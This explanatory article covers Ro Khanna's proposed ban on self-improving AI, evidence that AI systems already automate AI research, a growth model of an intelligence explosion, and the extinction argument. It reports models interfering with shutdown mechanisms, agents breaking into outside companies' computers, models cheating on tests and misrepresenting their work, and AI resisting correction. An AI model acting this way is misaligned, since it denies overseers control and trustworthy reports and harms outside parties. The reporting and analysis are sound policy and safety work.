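# Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act and its temporary ban on self-improving AI

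## What has Ro Khanna proposed, and how did he come to it?

The Human Control Over AI Act is a proposed United States law on the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House of Representatives, made it public on 28 September 2026. It would ban self-improving AI models until federal safeguards exist, create a federal agency to license the most advanced models, and set criminal penalties for staff who disable safety controls. Explaining his reason for the proposal, Khanna told the news channel CNBC, which broke the story, "There's actually a civilizational extinction risk."

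So far the public has only a summary of the bill, not its text. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, explains that Khanna gave the summary to CNBC first and that The Next Web, the technology site Stan writes for, had not seen the bill. The missing text matters because the central prohibition depends on what counts as a model improving itself. A few words in that definition could make the ban cover ordinary software work at an AI company, or almost nothing.

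Stan wrote that Khanna "plans to introduce" the bill, which means he had not yet introduced it. To introduce a bill in the House, a member hands in the text while the House is in session. The clerk assigns a number, the Speaker refers the bill to one or more committees, and the government prints the text for anyone to read. For example, U.S. Congress' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), an unrelated bill about military weapons with a similar name, has a number (H.R. 9729), a date (16 July 2026), a sponsor with three cosponsors, and a referral to the Committee on Armed Services. A bill that has only been announced has no such official record. No committee can take it up, and its author can still change any line or drop it.

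By early December 2026 no number, text or cosponsor for the Human Control Over AI Act had come to light. Ro Khanna's office lists press releases for the Illegal War Refund Act (17 September) and the Free Child Care for America Act (14 November), but none for the AI bill as of 24 November. Its news page, checked up to 17 November, does not mention the bill either. These omissions are suggestive but not conclusive, because Khanna evidently gives some bills to a news outlet without issuing a release. On 29 October the news page carried a report that he was introducing a bill for a Truth and Accountability Commission, which he had first shared with The Hill, and the list of press releases omits that bill too.

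Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) is inconsistent about whether the bill has been introduced. Its headline puts the introduction in the future, while its short description has Khanna already introducing the legislation. The headline fits the other evidence better, so it is safest to describe the bill as announced.

### What the summary contains

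According to Stan's account, the ban would cover recursive self-improvement and any model that alters its own basic goals, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. A new federal agency would write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, audit the most advanced ones and regulate the chips they depend on. Independent auditors would work inside every leading lab and report directly to the agency. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would those who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. To discourage China and other rivals from building dangerous AI, the administration would seek enforceable international agreements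 and targeted export controls.

The ban is a moratorium, or temporary legal prohibition. It would end only when federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity, and the summary gives no end date. The bill would create that agency, which does not exist yet. Congress would have to pass the law, and the agency would have to hire people who understand the technology and write its rules, before a company could apply for approval. The ban could easily last years, and it would stay in place if the agency never approved anything.

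### Three terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago is an ordinary model now. The same general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and answer a question about medicine, while older AI systems typically did one job. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier labs. Stan names four whose models the new agency would concentrate on: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

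Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system makes a better AI system, which then makes an even better one. Headline writers shorten it to "recursive AI", and Khanna often says "RSI".

The loop is like a shop owner hiring a manager and asking that manager to find a replacement who is better at the job, including at finding replacements. A month later the replacement does the same, and so on. If each manager really is a better judge than the last, the shop may improve very fast. But the owner chose only the first manager. By the seventh, the owner depends on people he never interviewed to decide what "better" means, and a small misunderstanding in the original instructions may have carried through every appointment since.

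AI research and engineering involves writing the code that trains a new model, choosing the data, running experiments to find out which changes help, and testing the result. A model that is good at these tasks can do some of them for its successor. If the successor is even better at them, the next round may go faster or bring a larger gain. But each round could also run into harder problems or a shortage of chips, which would slow the loop down.

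The loop differs from automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers, with or without human review. A lab whose engineers read and approve every change a model suggests has automated some of its research, but people still decide what the next model will be. If the lab removed that review and let each new model continue the work of the previous one, it would be much closer to what Khanna wants to ban. Many cases fall between these two, and it is unclear from the summary which of them the bill would ban.

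Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the shop, this would happen when the owner tries to dismiss the current manager and finds that the manager has changed the locks. People usually worry about it together with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Either can occur without the other, but the danger lies in having both at once. A misaligned system causes only a nuisance or an accident if people can switch it off, and a system whose aims happen to be good does little harm even if nobody can.

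These definitions help explain why the summary pairs its prohibitions. A model that rewrites its own shutdown controls threatens human control directly, while one that builds its successor threatens it indirectly, since people may understand each new generation a little less than the last and have less time to study it.

### From jobs to extinction

Khanna's earlier public remarks on AI were mostly about work and money. In September 2025, he said he wanted "safeguards and regulations" and did not want AI to deepen the country's economic divides (Axios, *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI*, 2025). He proposed a government agency, a "future workforce administration", that would hire young people out of school for a few years "so their skills don't atrophy".

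In an opinion piece for Fox News, Khanna wrote "I am not an AI doomer" (someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe) and called himself "an AI democratist" instead. The first of the piece's seven principles, keeping humans in the loop, was about employment. Khanna wanted the country's 3.5 million truck drivers to stay in the cabs of self-driving trucks, just as pilots stay in the cockpit. The principle sounds like the title of his later bill, but it does not address whether anyone could shut down a model that resisted being shut down.

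Khanna seems to have held his concern about jobs alongside a graver worry about AI, rather than converting from one to the other, though he seems to have spoken mostly about jobs. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, on the fear that a system smarter than people would make itself independent of them to protect itself. Khanna, in Sanders's company, agreed that this was "a real risk", according to Common Dreams.

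Khanna was slower to accept a halt. Digital Watch's *Stanford speech warns of AI tsunami* describes his February 2026 appearance with Sanders at Stanford University. Sanders called for a moratorium on the expansion of data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run their models, so that lawmakers could catch up. Khanna rejected a complete moratorium and spoke of steering AI's growth.

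Seven months later, Khanna proposed a moratorium himself. He could consistently oppose a halt to new data centers and support a ban on self-improving models. The halt would slow every use of AI, from drug research to customer service, by restricting the supply of computing power, while the ban targets only one activity. But the September plan would also require a government license to train any frontier model, which is a strong form of steering and goes much further than anything reported from the Stanford event.

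Khanna's position on data centers themselves has barely changed. In August he introduced a resolution that would give communities more say over how data centers are built and run. It calls for keeping them out of residential areas and at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools, childcare facilities, hospitals and nursing homes, according to his office's *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026). The resolution covers where data centers go and how they affect neighbors, and it would not cap the amount of computing in the country.

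The dedicated agency is the part of the bill with the clearest precedent in Khanna's own record. In June, between the Stanford event and the bill, he called for an independent federal body for AI like the nuclear regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors before they may operate, keeps its own inspectors at the plants, and can order an operator to shut down. The September summary of the bill describes much the same system, with licenses for training and deployment and auditors stationed inside the labs.

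### The China committee

Khanna also came to the bill through his work on foreign policy. He is the ranking member, or most senior member from the minority party, of the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In most of its work on AI, the committee has treated China as a rival that the United States must stay ahead of. In April it held a hearing on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge. Khanna questioned witnesses there about distillation, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Distillation is the practice of training one model on the answers of another, which lets a company copy part of a competitor's ability at a fraction of the cost.

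By September his emphasis had shifted to a danger that the United States and China share. On 20 September he discussed the misuse of AI on the CBS program *Face the Nation*, an appearance that KYMA's *California congressman on potential AI misuse and AI Force* (2026) summarizes. The next day he gave a speech in New York on American strategy toward China. The Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP list its first subject as "U.S.-China safeguards to prevent the loss of human control of AI", ahead of economic competitiveness, deterrence and diplomacy. He timed the speech to President Trump's meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, due to take place in Washington three days later. On 23 September Khanna convened a hearing on a possible agreement between the two countries, and all eleven Democrats on the committee urged Trump to make AI a central topic of the meeting. On 26 September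 the news page of Khanna's office listed a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on how to work with China on AI safety. The bill followed two days later, and letters to Chinese AI companies came soon after.

The bill seems to apply at home several of the terms Khanna has proposed for an agreement with China. At a later hearing, in early December, he recalled five principles he had set out for such an agreement. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) lists them: a worldwide pause on recursive self-improvement, a worldwide pause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Khanna defined as AI that exceeds human capabilities, compulsory kill switches, compulsory audits, and verification that Beijing keeps to the rules. The summary of the bill includes a pause on recursive self-improvement, kill switches and audits, but not a pause on AGI. That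 is a substantial omission if one takes the treaty principles at face value, because a lab could in theory reach AGI with human engineers in charge at each step. The ban on self-improving models would not stop such a lab, though the agency might by refusing it a license.

Khanna also told the December hearing that losing the AI race to China would be "an economic and national security nightmare" and that Chinese misuse of AI was a strong case for staying ahead. Later in the same speech, he said "We need to stop AGI while we can", adding that it might be a reality by the end of the next Congress, according to the fuller version of the dispatch, Prokerala's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*. These aims can be compatible, since a country can try to lead in the AI that exists while refusing to build a more dangerous kind. But the labs usually give staying ahead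 as their reason for building the next model, so Khanna would need some way to separate staying ahead from building the more dangerous kind in practice.

Khanna opened the same speech with his old theme of jobs and inequality, and with a call for Congress to tax AI as well as regulate it.

### Appeals from inside the industry

When Khanna went to CNBC, people inside the AI companies had been calling for a slower pace for some months. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the labs signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The title refers to deliberately setting how fast the most capable models advance, rather than leaving it to competition as happens now. The statement doesn't bind any company, but it carries weight because the signatories see the work up close and many of them stand to gain financially if it goes quickly.

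An employee, or even a whole lab, can do little alone to slow AI development. A company that slows down by itself falls behind its competitors, and they keep advancing the frontier at about the same speed. This is why people in the industry who call for restraint tend to end up appealing to governments.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the theme in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". ABC7 New York's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei argued for a global slowdown in AI development and called on the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. China's foreign ministry objected on 14 September. The two requests partly conflict, because a global slowdown needs China's consent, or at least its restraint, and China is less likely to offer either to a country that is trying to hold back its industry.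 But one might argue that American companies can safely slow down only while they have a comfortable lead, and that curbs on China protect that lead. Which effect is stronger depends on Beijing's motives, and the foreign ministry's reaction is at least weak evidence that curbs would make China less willing to cooperate.

Later that month, the heads of major AI firms made a similar plea to the United Nations, asking it to set controls on the technology they were designing (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The same week, Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Over the preceding summer, AI agents under test had broken into the computers of outside companies. Khanna's announcement thus came as the people building frontier models were themselves asking for limits.

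### Whose bill is it?

Khanna said that the bill came out of conversations with AI safety nonprofits, not requests from the executives. He told CNBC that he wanted it to be "a model to give voice to the AI safety community".

Model Evaluation and Threat Research, or METR, measures what AI agents can do without human help, including how long a task they can complete, and looks for signs that they could do serious harm or escape human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is one of the oldest organizations in the field. It holds that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, and it campaigns for an international halt. Palisade Research runs experiments that demonstrate dangerous AI behavior to the public and policymakers. It is best known for tests in which models interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down.

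The summary does not record which group suggested which part of the bill. A plausible guess is that the auditors inside the labs came from METR, the moratorium from MIRI, and the protection of kill switches from Palisade. But a group that was consulted may not have helped draft the bill, and one that did may still dislike the result. The three groups also have very different aims. METR focuses on measurement, which is useful under almost any policy. MIRI wants the race to superintelligence stopped, and might consider a ban that lifts once an agency is satisfied far too weak.

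Khanna has a political reason to stress the nonprofits' role. When a company asks for regulation, its critics suspect that it wants rules it can afford and its smaller competitors cannot. Licensing readily attracts that suspicion because a large lab can pay for lawyers, auditors and insurance more easily than a new one can. Khanna responds to it in advance by naming the nonprofits as his source, though the effect on small companies would be the same whoever had the idea. He also has little faith in the industry's good intentions. "AI companies will not regulate themselves," he said in December.

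Khanna also differs from the executives less in substance than in tone. Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown and for curbs on China. Khanna's summary includes a moratorium on one kind of AI development, a push for enforceable international agreements, and targeted export controls. The bill clearly differs from a voluntary appeal in how it would treat domestic labs. They could be refused licenses and could not turn auditors away, and their staff could face criminal charges.

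Of the three nonprofits, MIRI has the most visible continuing connection with Khanna. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was one of the three witnesses at the December hearing, alongside Ben Angel Chang of the Center for American Continuity and Janet Egan of the Institute for Progress. IANS's long report on the hearing includes Khanna's explanation of recursive self-improvement and his call for a worldwide pause on it, but does not mention the Human Control Over AI Act.

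## How far do AI systems already build their successors?

AI systems already do much of the work of building new models, while people choose the goals, step in when the systems fail, and decide what to train and release. The self-improvement loop that Khanna wants to ban therefore exists in part. Its speed depends on how much the remaining human work slows it and on steps that are hard to speed up, such as a three-month training run.

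Agents do most of the automated work. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again.

### From an idea to a finished model

AI agents contribute least to the first step in making a model, which is deciding what to try. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* sorts the output of the company's coding agents by type of work, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share. People at OpenAI set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

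That division of labor may not last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper also describes an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. Workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference, so this was more a proof of concept than evidence that AI systems now do good science alone.

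AI has taken over writing code more completely than any other step in AI development. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures collected by Chan and colleagues. But code volume is a weak measure of progress, because a researcher who decides on a ten-line change may contribute more than the agent that writes a thousand lines around it.

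In August 2026, OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI also had far more computing power by then, so agents don't account for the whole increase. Their help with fixing broken experiments is easier to see. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

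Models also need data to learn from, and they increasingly produce their own. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt the same problem many times while a program checks the answers, and then learn from the attempts that worked. This is much harder in fields like biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. AI research is closer to programming, since an agent can make a change, run a test and see whether the score went up.

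Training is the long computation that turns the data into a model. Watching training runs for faults is one of the things agents do best, but people decide whether to scale a system up or pause it. People also make the final judgment when they evaluate the finished model. Agents can write and run tests, but Chan and colleagues point out that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A lab that let such a system grade its successor would need another way to check the grade.

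### How often do agents succeed?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it said it had met an interim goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

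OpenAI published new measurements on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

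The great strength of these rates is that they come from real work rather than a test. OpenAI looked at tasks its researchers had given to agents and estimated how long each would take a person. But the September version of the study relied on an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome, which may have been disproportionately failures.

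The researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. If they kept back tasks they expected an agent to fail, the rates overstate the agents' ability. If they assigned harder work each month as their trust grew, the rates understate the improvement. Nor does 46% of tasks amount to 46% of research, because nobody asks an agent to decide what the company should work on next year. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI itself maintains humans are "still central" to AI development, even though its heaviest users run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

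Anthropic instead estimates the share of its research and development that AI systems complete autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this estimate rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It is not comparable to the other company's percentage, which is a success rate on delegated tasks, but both rose steeply within a few months.

### The length of a task

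METR measures agents by their time horizon, a common measure of the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. According to Chan and colleagues, the horizon at first doubled roughly every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three.

METR is now struggling to measure the best models. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. According to *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It was also running out of hard tasks, since only 5 of the 228 in its test suite took people 16 hours or longer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,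 2026) presented METR's latest tests of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

A long task horizon on a test may also be a poor guide to performance at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared task lengths inside OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's trend. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times longer than those observed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those observed at Google. Naam reasonably attributes the gap to real work being messier than a benchmark. Test problems have clear instructions and a way to score the answer, while understanding a researcher's request often requires a year of shared context.

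Naam's comparison is evidence against forecasts that treat the length of the tasks AI systems can complete in tests as a measure of the work they can do in a real job. It is much weaker evidence that progress is slow. In OpenAI's own figures, which Naam relies on, agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Why faster parts need not make a faster whole

If AI makes 80% of the work of building a model ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, a project that used to take 100 days takes 28, with 8 days for the automated part and 20 for the rest. The project as a whole is only about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the rest would still take 20 days, so the project could never be more than five times faster.

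Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. People also end up spending most of their time on the untouched 20%, which now fills 20 of the 28 days. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort. Training runs also limit the speedup. If a lab needed six months for each new model and three of those went to the training run, perfectly automating everything else would only double its pace.

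So an agent's success rate can't show how much faster AI as a whole is advancing. The most thorough outside attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August, METR spent eleven weeks inside the company with a small team, whose combined hours came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

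METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

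The result is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent gains look too large, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The result also depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace.

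It is even harder to say how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed about 80%, but called the judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. However, METR thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Progress also sped up in April 2024, when AI agents were doing little research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast that month, at roughly the time labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can evidently produce a speed-up as large as the one METR now attributes mostly to AI labor.

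Readers cannot check METR's guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and responsible if one fears a race, but the public still sees only part of the argument for METR's conclusion. The government could not fill the gap either. It has no reliable way to track how fast these internal capabilities are growing, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides.

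METR's estimate is still somewhat persuasive because its own team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting it. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

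In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less certain. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers from the unpublished version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

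Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, believes the company has already met it.

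### A model of the loop

Whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups is a separate question from how large it is today. Economists have a standard model of such feedback, which they developed to study innovation in general.

Let S be the level of AI software, roughly how much a lab can get out of a fixed stock of chips. Its growth depends on two numbers. The return to research effort, λ, measures how much faster progress goes when effort increases. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the pace. The other number, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from the web pages used to train models, a gain that researchers have already made and can't repeat.

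With research effort E, the model is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × E^λ

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, or better ones, so E grows in proportion to S. Putting that into the equation and dividing by S gives the proportional growth rate:

(1/S) × dS/dt = c × S^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Everything depends on the sign of λ−β. If it is positive, each improvement makes the next come sooner. If it is negative, ideas get harder faster than the researchers improve, and growth slows. At exactly zero, software keeps doubling at a steady pace.

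Suppose λ−β is 0.2 and the first doubling of S takes time T. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next one takes about 13% less time. The total time, T + 0.87T + 0.76T + ..., never exceeds about 7.7T. Taken literally, this result means software would become infinitely good in a finite time, which can't happen because chips have physical limits and some problems must be solved in order. It is more sensibly read as saying that progress speeds up until it reaches such a limit.

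With λ−β at −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Progress keeps slowing but never stops, and the total time has no upper limit. Making the software about a thousand times better takes ten doublings, which last 5.8T in the accelerating case and 20T in the slowing one. Software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues use. If T is 4.5 months, the thousandfold improvement takes a little over two years if progress accelerates and seven and a half if it slows. Small differences in λ and β, which are hard to measure, therefore determine whether the result is an upheaval or something more like ordinary technological progress.

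The model begins on the day of full automation, and the jump in research effort that day could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research, so the chips could run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, while a frontier lab employs only thousands. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models do, and that every chip now serving customers would be used for research.

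### What are the numbers?

The main estimates come from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues average the results across the three areas and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference of 0.39 is well within the range where progress accelerates. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times faster than today.

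Researchers often quote the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so acceleration looks more likely, but a slowdown is still possible.

The central values may also be biased. Labs were buying chips rapidly during the years studied, and some of the apparent improvement in software was probably possible only because of the extra hardware. Chan and colleagues accept that this biases the ratio upward. Other omissions bias it downward. Most estimates ignore improvements that labs make after a model's initial training, and they treat a better researcher as equivalent to several average ones, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may never replace a genius. Ho and Whitfill also measured research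 effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, a crude proxy that could be too high or too low.

All of this assumes that AI does the whole job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops that assumption and separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency gains make AI researchers cheaper to run, so a lab can have more of them. Capability gains let them take over tasks that only people could do before. In this model, research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates: how fast effective computing power grows, and how fast the limit set by human-only tasks eases as AI takes over more of them. If a lab had a billion cheap AI researchers but none could choose a good research direction, it would still have to wait for people who can. The 80% arithmetic applies here too, except that the remaining 20% can shrink over time, and the outcome depends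 on how fast it does.

### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas, and many ideas can only be tested in experiments that use a lot of computing power. If the number of these AI researchers rose a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze this using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra chips. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, and a software-only explosion looks possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits useful research effort, no matter how many AI researchers a lab runs. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier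 to find as software improved, and so much easier that a constant team of human researchers would have set one off too. Since human researchers have not done this, a σ below 1 would be strong evidence against the explosion hypothesis.

The available data are too limited for a firm answer. Chan and colleagues report that a software-only explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. Nobody outside the labs knows whether experiments do need this. A technique that helps a small model may not help a large one, so a lab may have to test at full scale. But researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments with some success, and automated researchers might get much better at it. They might also find ways to run each experiment with less computing power.

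In August, OpenAI imposed security restrictions on work with its most capable model, and the share of chips going to that work fell by 59% in a week. Other projects took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This is a little evidence that OpenAI has more experiments in mind than chips to run them on, and the company itself thinks computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. But AI development could still accelerate while chips are scarce, since a shortage may simply mean that each chip has become more valuable.

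According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is probably the best-informed opinion from outside the labs, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

### When could the loop close?

METR's assessment substantially changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, studies when a "superhuman AI researcher" might arrive. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them with the earliest prediction had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35%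 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They took METR's estimates to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times faster. This is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times more productive, since better staff do not shorten a training run or add chips. From there they tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
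| Continue the recent pace of progress in a straight line | by the end of 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Run their full model, keeping only the cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the overall forecast, so a mistake there would affect much of the rest. The group's own model had also performed badly. In even its most aggressive version, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4%, and Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain the error. This may mean that events are moving faster than even the pessimists expected, or that the model's next run deserves less trust.

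Other forecasts fall in a similar range. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual work) within a year. Chan and colleagues extend METR's trend in task length and forecast that AI systems will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, close to OpenAI's target date. Naam's evidence is strongest against forecasts like this one, which assume that test results carry over to real projects.

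No lab has disclosed an AI system that builds its successors without human involvement. In September OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Over the preceding six months, more than half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, people were still closely involved in about three quarters of the work in August. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching that level.

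## How could self-improving AI lead to human extinction?

Khanna's phrase "civilizational extinction risk" refers to an argument that AI safety researchers have developed over many years. It has five premises:

1. AI systems come to improve AI quickly, and go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.
2. The aims of those systems are not reliably the ones their developers intended.
3. Errors in the aims pass to successor systems faster than people can find and correct them.
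4. A system with the wrong aims gains the means to resist correction.
5. Such a system could kill everyone.

A critic needs to refute only one of these five claims to defeat the argument. MIRI, one of the nonprofits Khanna consulted, defends all five in their strongest form. Its research leaders put the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon, according to MIRI's *The Problem*. A far smaller chance of extinction might justify Khanna's temporary ban.

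### MIRI's case and the replies to it

Whether AI progress will feed on itself depends partly on research returns and chips. MIRI argues that nothing would keep AI at the human level once it reached that level. The Go program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the game to better than any human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a lab can often enlarge an AI system just by connecting more chips.

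But Go is a narrow game with a clear winner. In broader work, AI systems have for years been better than professionals at some tasks and worse at others. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, a defender of the essay suggests a more modest claim, that within a handful of years of AI becoming competitive at a task, people usually can no longer compete. Another reader replies that this "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover", presumably because people would have some time with AI systems about as able as themselves, and could study their faults and use them for safety work. That is a good objection to the idea that AI abilities will jump suddenly past ours. It is less reassuring if this period has already begun and lasts only a few years, because the outcome then depends on how well people use it.

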